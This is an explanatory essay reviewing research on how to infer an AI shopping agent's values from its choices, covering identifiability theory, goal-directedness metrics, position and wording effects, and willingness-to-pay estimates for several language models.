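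It is easier to know what a chooser wants when it is an AI agent, because an experimenter can tell it what to want. For example, they could ask the agent to spend as little as possible and then add the $30 delivery charge. If the agent still buys the $15 pair, it is bad at saving money, and the same purchase without the instruction is weak evidence about its values. If it switches only when told to save, it more likely bought the $15 pair without the instruction because it wasn't trying to save money. This assumes that the instruction changes what the agent wants and not how carefully it plans.

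### Experiments that change the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an experimenter can learn by changing the environment. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care somewhat about square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls reveals that the agent does care about y, and even prefers it to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

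If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, the number of experiments needed to measure the reward function grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states the agent can be in and ε is the acceptable error. The experimenter first offers direct choices between states to find the best and the worst. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states and an acceptable error of 1%, this takes about 20 experiments, each of which reveals what the agent would do in every state.

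None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent could behave in any way, including the way the experimenter observed.

The method also requires the agent to act optimally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider such conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, as we would expect if it was pursuing the goal. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So an agent can respond to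 an irrelevant cue even while it pursues a goal, much as the agents shopping for a frugal user responded to discount badges.

Even if an agent is competent and we know what it wants, we may not know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they lead to opposite recommendations for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out either recommendation.

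For shopping agents, this is a reason to vary the features that will differ between the test shop and real ones, such as fees and return policies. If delivery is always free in the test shop, even a thousand purchases will reveal little about an agent's beliefs about delivery charges.

### Goals and rules as competing models

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between a goal and a rule into a calculation. They considered an object moving around a grid that contained four balloons. If the object was a "device", its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. If it was an "agent", it headed for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, they calculated

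P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over the possible rules.

The odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one when the object ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to a balloon. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent. The odds can favour a goal so clearly partly because there were only four goals but about 280 trillion possible rules. Together, the rules could explain almost any path, so the probability of any particular path under them was low.

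The answer depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals considered. An object that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device because the calculation had no category for noise.

Sometimes a goal and a rule are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues mention Dennett's example of a thermostat, which we can describe as following the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" or as having the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature. An agent that always buys the cheapest item is a similar case, because the rule "take the lowest price" is hardly shorter than the goal "prefer to pay less".

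### A worked example

The same kind of calculation can show which tests are worth running. Suppose an agent has repeatedly bought the cheapest headphones, and we consider three explanations equally likely. We can shuffle the products on the page or add the $30 delivery charge. The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of the same pick after a shuffle | Probability after the same pick | Chance of switching because of the charge | Probability after a switch | Probability after no switch |
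|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values low cost | 33% | 95% | 33% | 80% | 47% | 15% |
| It takes the lowest listed price | 33% | 95% | 33% | 10% | 6% | 69% |
| It guesses that the user wants to save | 33% | 95% | 33% | 80% | 47% | 15% |

To update the probabilities, we multiply each one by the chance of the result under that explanation, then rescale them to add up to 100%. After a switch, for example, the probability that the agent values low cost is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8), or 47%.

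Shuffling the products does not change the odds, because the same pick was equally likely under all three explanations. A hundred shuffles would not help either, though they could rule out an agent that takes the first product on the page. If the delivery charge makes the agent switch products, the odds that it values low cost rather than following the listed-price rule rise from 1:1 to 8:1. But the odds between a value and a guess about the user stay even, so we would need a test that changes the user to tell those two apart.

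Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that no test can change the odds between a perfect maximiser of "doing exactly this" and a rule-follower with the same policy, because any given result is as likely from one as from the other.

A related danger is that someone might say, after the agent has switched, that its rule was "take the lowest total" all along. A rule that is revised after every result can be made to fit any result, so it predicts nothing. To test a rule fairly, researchers should write it down before they run the experiment.

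### Is there a further fact to find?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests that if two explanations make the same predictions about every possible choice, there may be no further fact about which one is true. He describes an "intentional stance", in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might behave as the climate changes, whatever goes on in a bear's head.

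On this view, an agent values low cost if assuming that it does lets us predict its choices better than the alternatives would, including in shops where nobody has tested it. The reward for "doing exactly this" doesn't meet that standard, because we can't use it to predict a choice unless we already know what the agent will do.

On the opposing view, a goal is a state inside the agent that causes its behaviour. Two agents could then behave identically even if only one had the value, and we would have to look inside them to find out which. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could tell what Alice wants if we could see whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's confidence, as long as we knew what each part of the procedure represented.

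Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise problems for both approaches. Behavioural measures often compare what an agent does with the best way to reach a supposed goal. But in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other, so the comparison can't show whether the mouse wants cheese. Goals can also be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply to stop being hungry. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and calculating it quickly becomes unmanageable.

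Looking inside an agent is also difficult, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can search for cheese while being aware only of something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers they trained to identify a network's task from its weights (its learned numerical settings) did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against measurements inside a single agent, because comparing the weights of separately trained networks is a different problem from reading one network's activity as it makes a choice.

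Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, since any measurement only shows how well a model fits the system. But we can still test that fit. Someone who ascribes frugality to an agent can predict that it will avoid the delivery charge, and the prediction fails if the agent pays it. The problem of specificity is also manageable in practice, because a user mainly needs to distinguish goals that would lead to different purchases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings.

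### Lack of aim or lack of skill?

An agent that fails the delivery-charge test may lack the aim or only the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

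A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can therefore still score 1.

The researchers tested models from early 2025 or earlier on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its height measurements contained random errors, so it needed to measure each block several times. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it kept up that accuracy.

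Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each one once and carried on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

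We could apply this measure to default purchases. Suppose random purchases cost $50 on average, including delivery, and an agent pays $25 when told to find the lowest total but $45 when given no preference. By default, it saves only $5 of the $25 it could save, a score of 0.2. Lack of skill can't explain that result. A score close to 1 would be harder to interpret, because a good rule or a guess about the user could lead to the same savings.

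Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued goals stated in the prompt, whereas a default choice would have to reflect a goal the agent already has. They also note that training may give models competing objectives, such as finishing on time. An agent might score 0.2 because it values savings less than speed, so a low score is better evidence that the agent gives an aim little weight than that it lacks the aim.

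## Does the default survive changes of order, wording and layout?

Shuffling the products on a page can reveal how far an agent follows position instead of price, but it can't distinguish a value from a listed-price rule, as the worked example showed.

### What should and shouldn't change the choice

Suppose an agent values low cost. Its choice should stay the same when a researcher moves a product, paraphrases a description or converts every price from dollars to pounds, because none of this affects what anything costs. Its choice should respond when a cheaper option appears or a delivery charge rises. If x stands for the features that bear on the value and z for those that don't, then

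P(choice | x, z) = P(choice | x, z′)

for any two settings z and z′, while changes in x that favour an option should make the agent more likely to choose it.

Researchers have to name the value before they can sort features into x and z. A "Sponsored" tag is irrelevant to cost but may be evidence about quality. Even position is hard to classify, since many shops list popular or well-matched products first, and an agent that wants good headphones could reasonably favor those. If two identical pairs are tied at $15, an agent that values low cost can take the first one without acting against that value.

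Passing the first half of the test is weak evidence of a value, because the rule "take the lowest number" also gives the same choice after any reordering, any paraphrase or a conversion of all the prices. The rule can pick a more expensive pair when only some of the prices change currency. If a pound is worth $1.30, a pair listed at £14 costs $18.20, but the rule would pick it over a pair listed at $15. An agent that knows the exchange rate and whose goal is to save money would choose the $15 pair.

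An agent that fails this test may still have the aim, because it may have misread the page. Keeping the same default through irrelevant changes is therefore at most a necessary condition for having the aim, and only for an agent that sees the options correctly and has time to compare them.

### Eight products on a shuffled page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues measured position effects with ACES, a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and had to put one product in the cart. The prompt described a user with no particular requirements and asked for something that would work well for a typical person. The agent was therefore guessing what would suit a user, but neither a guess like that nor a value should depend on where a product appears on the page.

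The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version, the software placed the products in random positions, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Products in the top row were therefore no better, on average, than those in the bottom row.

To separate these influences, Besbes and colleagues fitted a choice model that gives each product a score, called its utility:

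U = b_row + b_column + b_price × ln(price) + b_rating × rating + …

The remaining terms cover tags, the number of reviews and the product itself. The chance of choosing a product is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products.

All three models in the main experiment favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. They also favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. According to the fitted statistical model, Claude would choose a given product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

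The same coefficients can express the value of a good position in money. Suppose a seller moves a product to the top row and multiplies its price by λ. The product's utility stays the same if

b_row − |b_price| × ln λ = 0, so λ = exp(b_row / |b_price|).

For Claude Sonnet 4, this gives exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.13. The last column of the table applies each multiple to an office lamp that costs $40 in the bottom row.

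| Model | Top-row coefficient | Price coefficient | Price multiple | Equally attractive price in the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.224 | −1.623 | 2.13 | $85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.045 | −1.612 | 1.91 | $76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | −2.190 | 1.17 | $47 |

For two of the three models, then, moving up one row offset roughly a doubling of the price. These figures extrapolate somewhat beyond the data, because the software usually changed prices by less than 35%, so few pages would have shown a product at double its normal price. But even a much smaller effect would count against the claim that these agents value low cost, since a lamp's position doesn't affect its price.

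### Can an agent ignore position when told to?

The effects persisted when Besbes and colleagues sent the products as a plain text list to test whether trouble with screenshots explained them. In Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high in first place as in eighth. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, by a factor of 2.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place.

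Alternatively, the agents may have taken rank as a hint about quality. The researchers therefore added an instruction to ignore position and judge products only on their descriptions, prices, ratings, reviews and perhaps tags. In another version, they also told the agents that the user was price sensitive. Applying the same formula to their September 2025 results gives these price multiples for the top row.

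| Model | Default prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.40 | 1.23 | 0.97 |

The instruction to ignore position helped only a little, so the agents probably weren't using rank deliberately. The sentence about price helped much more, mainly because it made the price coefficient three to six times as large. The agents could therefore choose mainly by price, although by default they mostly didn't. They still favoured low prices by default, but far less strongly than when they knew the goal was to save money.

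Position effects can also change when the model is updated, even if the shop stays the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview slightly disfavoured the top row (a coefficient of −0.071), while the final version clearly favoured it (0.586). The best-selling office lamp and the best-selling toilet paper also changed. Those new best-sellers prove little, because two versions of a model could have different values. It is harder to think of a value that would explain the reversal on the top row, so an accident of training seems more likely.

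Besbes and colleagues have since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Agents have become better at simple choices with one clearly best option, but strong position effects remain and still differ between providers and versions.

### When the better option costs nothing extra

In those simple choices, all eight products on the page were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. Choosing that product involved no trade-off, so any agent that cares at all about price or quality had a reason to pick it. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

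| Model | Price 1% lower | Price 10% lower | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Whether a miss counts against a value depends on why it happened, and the models' explanations fell into three groups. Some treated the products as identical, especially when the difference was small. This is a failure of perception and tells us nothing about the agent's values. Others noticed the better product but gave a reason for passing it over. They took the lower price for a pricing error or an outdated listing, preferred the "standard" price, or called the difference negligible. Someone who wants to save money might distrust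 a suspicious bargain, but it would be strange for them to give "I chose the standard price" as a reason. In the remaining cases, the model identified the cheapest or best-rated product and then bought a different one without justification. Only these cases count clearly against a value, provided that the explanation is accurate.

An inability to read prices can't fully explain GPT-4o's default choices, because it always found the one product within a budget when told to. However, finding the only fitness watch under $25 is easier than noticing that one of eight $40 lamps costs $39.60. A fairer check would be to show the agent the same page in a separate run and ask which lamp is cheapest. If it answers correctly every time but still buys a more expensive lamp by default, perception is not the problem. Everitt and colleagues checked their models' skill in a similar way.

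The results for Claude Sonnet 4 also complicate the calculation in the previous section. If its choices always followed the fitted model, a 1% discount would raise a product's chance of selection from 12.5% to about 12.7%, but it chose the discounted product 99.5% of the time. The agent evidently does not trade price against position at a fixed rate. The multiple of 2.13 is an average over pages on which the products differed in many ways at once, not the price increase the agent would knowingly accept for a place in the top row.

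Two explanations fit this pattern. The agent may want to save money, in which case it would always take the cheaper of two identical lamps but might be unsure whether a different lamp is worth $10 more, and position could then decide its choice. Or it may choose by whichever feature differs, and use position and badges when several do. The dominance tests can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a perfect score.

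More reasoning seems to reduce the influence of position. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models to field data on people. The agents searched more extensively than people did and were less deterred by low rank. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly in sessions with low reasoning effort. This matters for the ACES results because Besbes and colleagues ran their main experiment on models without extended reasoning. A position effect that fades as the agent reasons longer looks more like a shortcut under limited effort than a settled preference. An agent whose default survives reordering only at high effort may still have a value, but users who run it at lower effort will get the shortcut.

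### Swapping two options

With only two options, researchers can swap them and check whether the choice stays the same. *PriceBench*, a benchmark of 29 models, did this with pairs of New York hotels. In one pair, a three-star hotel cost $148 a night and a four-star hotel cost $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel in both orders, while Gemma3 4B chose the more expensive one in both. Five small models took the first option at least 88% of the time across all the pairs, much as GPT-4.1 Nano took the first product it viewed in the tests by Cherep and colleagues. Because these five choose mostly by position, any estimate of their other preferences would be noise, so *PriceBench* leaves them out of its price analysis.

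GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option close to half the time. A model would choose it exactly half the time if it picked the same hotel in both orders for every pair, or if it picked the first option in both orders for half of the pairs and the second option in both orders for the rest.

*Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports order effects that depend on how good the options are. When GPT-4o mini compared pairs of résumés, it favoured the first candidate if both were in the top quality tier and the second if both were in one of the three lower tiers. Opposite biases like these can cancel out in an average, but they still show up in a count of the pairs where swapping the order changes which candidate is chosen.

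LechMazur (2026) counted reversals in a different task, judging two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model changed its verdict in 45% of the decisive pairs when the order changed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%, the highest rate of any model tested. The two versions were nearly equal in quality, whereas hotels can differ by a star and $133 a night. The same model may therefore look stable or unstable depending on how close the options are, so a stability score means little unless the researcher also reports that gap. For a shopping agent, the useful result would be how large a saving must be before swapping the order stops changing the choice.

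*PriceBench* also provides evidence on the other half of the criterion, that an agent should respond to changes that matter. For GPT-5.4 and most of the other highly price-sensitive models, each extra dollar made a hotel less attractive by about the same amount, whether the price started at $100 or $800. This is hard to explain by a rule based only on which hotel is cheaper. It is better evidence of weighing costs than the flat responses to price cuts that Cherep and colleagues found, although an agent guessing what travellers want would produce the same pattern.

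When the models chose among three hotels instead of two, their ranking by price sensitivity stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But GPT-5.4's price coefficient shrank by about 30%, and that of Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, went from −0.40 to −2.20. How much a dollar matters shouldn't depend on the number of hotels shown. Still, these coefficients also depend on how erratic a model's choices are, so a smaller one may reflect noisier choices rather than less concern about price.

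### Rewriting a product's title

Besbes and colleagues tested wording by giving one seller an AI assistant. The assistant received the page, the product's features and competitors' sales, and suggested a new title without inventing any features. The researchers then ran the same 200 shuffled pages with the old title and with the new one.

One of the products was a desk mat whose old title listed several near-synonyms, such as "desk pad protector", "office desk mat" and "desk blotter". The new title was shorter, added the word "large" right after the brand name and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward. The dimensions, material and price stayed the same. The mat's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by about 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The change for Gemini 2.5 Flash was small enough to be due to chance.

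This was one of the largest effects. In three-quarters of the 24 combinations of model and product category, a new title made no clear difference, and the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points. Defaults therefore often survive a single attempt at rewriting the title. Frugality doesn't easily explain the exceptions, because no price had changed. A concern for quality explains them more easily, since a clearer title can help a buyer notice that a mat is waterproof. A stricter test would use paraphrases that give the same facts equal prominence.

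### Asking for the same preference in two ways

Researchers can also change the question instead of the page. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

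The answers should fit together. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $200 for room A, listed at $150, and up to $260 for room B, listed at $180. Room A then leaves the traveller $50 better off and room B $80, so B's price could rise by

(260 − 180) − (200 − 150) = $30

before the traveller stopped caring which room to take. If the model instead answers $5, or says that B would have to get cheaper, no single set of valuations fits all its answers.

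Ford and colleagues repeated each question and averaged the answers so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They then looked for the valuations that best fit all the averages, without restricting how an item's features could contribute to its value. Large discrepancies remained across the six models, particularly between the two types of question.

These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are most relevant to the explanation that an agent guesses what its user wants. If the guess changes with the form of the question, an agent could buy different rooms for the same person depending on how its software phrases the request, even if its aims stayed the same. The test assumes that each dollar counts the same, which may not be true for a tenant whose rent takes up most of their income. It also requires exact sums of money, and an agent might give inconsistent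 sums while making consistent choices.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US Federal Reserve, studied models' choices in games based on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Most models favoured equal splits. Taken at face value, these choices implied a stronger aversion to inequality than people show in similar experiments. But when the researchers reframed the game, for example by masking its social context, the models shifted towards keeping the larger payoff.

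A player who cares about fairness needs to know that someone else receives the rest of the money. If the masked version hides this, a fair player would also keep more. The models' shift would then be a response to a relevant change, and it wouldn't show that they never cared about equality and were only reacting to social language. A better test would keep the second person in plain view and vary only the wording, for example by using "share" or "allocate".

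Cook and colleagues also put models in a job search in which they had to accept a wage offer or wait for another, and used the models' decisions to work out how much each one discounted future income. Some of the decisions fitted no consistent set of preferences. A default can therefore be unstable because the model lacks consistent preferences, not just because the layout or wording changed.

### People are sensitive to framing too

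Framing effects don't rule out values, since people have values and framing still affects their choices. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) cites experiments on framing in dictator games with human players, including one on using framing to promote helping. Besbes and colleagues point out that human shoppers also favour high-ranked products and respond to platform endorsements. In the experiment with social security numbers, an arbitrary pair of digits changed what people would pay for chocolate, but nobody concludes from this that they didn't care about money.

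The comparison does not excuse every failure, because human inconsistency has limits. Ford and colleagues cite research on intransitive preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People report these mostly among options they like about equally, and gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random error. If an agent's choice reflects a value, an irrelevant change may tip a near-tie but should not regularly overturn a large difference, unless the agent failed to see the difference. Some of the models' errors also have no known human counterpart. According to *Fragile Preferences*, nobody has reported people switching from favouring the first option when all are good to favouring later ones when all are poor.

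We also attribute values to people based on evidence unrelated to framing. A frugal person may pick up whatever is at eye level in the supermarket, but they also mend their clothes, compare insurance quotes and turn down expensive holidays. Without such a record for an agent, we have to rely more on the size of the framing effect. On ordinary ACES pages, a move to the top row offset a 17% price increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 113% increase for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's result is consistent with an agent that tries to save money but is sometimes careless. Claude's much larger effect makes it hard to say that low cost guides its default choices, even though it almost never misses a 1% discount on an otherwise identical product.

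## Will the agent give anything up to keep its default?

On Schwartz's account, an agent's values should show in what it gives up for them. Choosing the cheaper of two identical lamps requires no sacrifice, so the evidence that the agent values saving money is stronger if it accepts a worse rating, searches five more pages or disobeys an instruction for a lower price.

Animal researchers use the same idea because they can't ask an animal what it wants. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) describes experiments on "motivational trade-offs", which examine how flexibly an animal balances competing needs and so how strong its preferences are.

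A rule can also lead an agent to give something up. An agent that follows the rule "take the cheapest" will choose the worst-rated lamp in the shop if it costs a cent less than the others. How the agent's choice changes as it has to give up more is therefore the useful evidence.

### The money belongs to the user

A shopper who pays $10 for a longer warranty has $10 less to spend on other things. An agent that buys the same warranty loses nothing, because the money is the user's, and it loses nothing by declining, because the user is the one who goes without the warranty. Such choices reveal an exchange rate that the agent applies on the user's behalf, as a purchasing manager does for a company, but an agent that only guesses what its user would pay will have an exchange rate too.

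To test whether the agent will give something up to keep its default, an experimenter needs something the agent itself can lose. There are at least four candidates, each with a weakness.

| Possible cost to the agent | How to impose it | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | Put the cheapest item several pages deep | Steps may cost the agent nothing |
| A lower task score | Award more points for a different choice | An agent told to maximise points may just be obeying |
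| A conflicting instruction | Have the shop ask the agent to favour a sponsor | An agent can care about price and still defer to the shop |
| Another aim it shows | Give the cheapest item poor ratings | Both aims may come from a guess about the user |

Extra steps are easy to impose in a mock shop. Suppose the cheapest headphones are on the fifth page of results, and the first page states the lowest price available, because an agent can't give up steps for a saving it doesn't know about. If every extra page counts against the agent's choice by c and every dollar by b, the agent will go to page five when

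b × saving > c × 4.

An agent that goes to page five to save $8 but not to save $4 acts as if avoiding each extra page is worth between $1 and $2. An agent that follows the rule "take the lowest price on this page" never leaves the first page, however large the saving. The experimenter would also have to tell the agent to find the cheapest pair in some runs, to check that it can reach page five.

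Whether an agent gives anything up by taking extra steps probably depends on the agent. Extra steps may be a sacrifice for the agents that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested, which tended to stop early, but not for the more thorough searchers in Wadi and Ma's shopping sessions.

### What is a hotel club worth?

Most measurements so far use the user's money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals et al., 2026) gave models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in price, floor, view, minibar, cancellation terms, and whether they came with a smartphone and access to the hotel club. The prompt described a user who relied on the assistant to make all their decisions, and the model had to answer A or B.

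From such choices, researchers can work out a willingness to pay, the largest price increase at which the chooser still takes the option with a given feature. They start with a choice model like the one Besbes and colleagues fitted, in which each room has a utility

U = b_club × club + b_price × price + …

Here "club" is 1 if the room includes club access and 0 if it doesn't, and b_price is negative. The chance of choosing a room follows the same S-shaped (logistic) curve as in the earlier headphones example, with the room's lead in utility in place of d/5.

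Now suppose that the rooms are identical except that A includes the club and costs Δ more. The chooser is indifferent when the utilities are equal:

b_club + b_price × Δ = 0, so Δ = b_club / |b_price|.

Reusens and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation (σ, a measure of spread) before fitting the model, so their coefficients, β, have to be converted back:

willingness to pay = (β_club / |β_price|) × (σ_price / σ_club).

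For GPT-4o, β_club was 3.72 and β_price was −3.12. Half of the rooms had club access, which gives a σ of 0.5, and the five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 were equally common, which gives a σ of 565.7. The result is

(3.72 / 3.12) × (565.7 / 0.5) ≈ HK$1,349,

or about US$175 a night. With the same coefficients, and leaving out a small lean towards one position, the fitted model predicts these choices between otherwise identical rooms:

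| Extra price of the room with club access | Chance that GPT-4o chooses it |
|---|---|
| HK$400 | 99% |
| HK$800 | 95% |
| HK$1,200 | 69% |
| HK$1,600 | 20% |

The smooth decline comes from the logistic formula, which produces a smooth curve even for an agent with an abrupt cut-off. The curve therefore doesn't show that the agent is weighing its options carefully. Reusens and colleagues point out that their figures are averages, not the prices at which a model switches.

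The next table gives their estimates in Hong Kong dollars. The figures for people come from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan. Adjusting for inflation would raise them by about 18%.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
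| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

All three models would spend far more of the user's money on the club than people spent of their own. That is hard to reconcile with a strong default towards low cost, at least in hotels. Paying for free cancellation is easier to defend, since it can save money if plans change. Llama's estimate of HK$1,874 for the club is less certain than it looks, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

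The description of the club greatly affected the figures. The original prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut these details and said only whether the user had access, Llama's figure fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders of the rooms, the figure roughly halved for all three models. A longer description of the harbour view, mentioning famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

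This is partly reasonable, because breakfast is worth something and a guest who doesn't know what a club offers should pay less for it. But a model could guess that a hotel club serves food and drinks, and famous people's boats add little to a view. An agent with a settled sense of what these things are worth to a guest should be swayed less by the description. A hotel could probably get current agents to pay more by writing more about its club.

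Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These often chose the first room regardless of its features, and some estimates implied a preference for higher prices. Dividing by b_price doesn't give a meaningful price when b_price is positive, so the researchers left these models out. For the larger models, information about the user raised or lowered the estimates substantially, as it would if the models were guessing what that user would pay.

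### Being paid to wait, walk or suffer

The reverse question is how much money the user must be offered before an agent accepts an inconvenience on the user's behalf. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models that are now old. The user could earn a reward by waiting for an appointment, walking to another location, waiting for food while hungry or taking a painful electric shock. The researchers varied the reward from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

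| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

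Most of the models switched from refusing to accepting within a narrow range of rewards, and they rarely switched back. Some of the differences in the reward they required also make sense. Five of the six required a larger reward for an hour's wait with an empty stomach than for an hour in a waiting room.

An agent may switch abruptly because it weighs money against comfort or because it applies a cut-off such as "accept a euro or more". We can tell these apart by increasing the inconvenience and checking whether the agent requires more money. Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, roughly five times what it required for one hour, which fits weighing. Llama also accepted up to five hours for about €1, but it already required that much for one hour. It accepted any shock below two-thirds of the user's tolerance for about €1 as well. The prompt stated each reward as a number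 of euros and a number of cents, so Llama may have switched when the number of euros went from 0 to 1. But it required more for walking and hunger, so this can't be its only rule.

In one study, Llama 3.3 70B would sell an hour of the user's time for less than a euro. In the other, it would spend about US$244 of the user's money on access to a hotel club. Both prompts included the statement that the user relied on the model for all their decisions. The settings differ, but it is hard to explain both answers with one view of the user's money and comfort.

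The models sometimes turned down money offered for nothing in return, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. Every model did this in at least one of the four scenarios. When the researchers asked why, models often said the offer was suspicious. People are wary of free offers too, so these refusals are weak evidence of how much a model cares about money.

### Giving up coins and points

Tagliabue and Dung tested something closer to a cost that falls on the agent. They let three Claude models explore a virtual environment with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on topics the model had said it liked, and another held criticism of the model. The other two contained coding problems and repetitive tasks. In the cost condition, the agent had 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the preferred room or 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering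 the preferred room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition.

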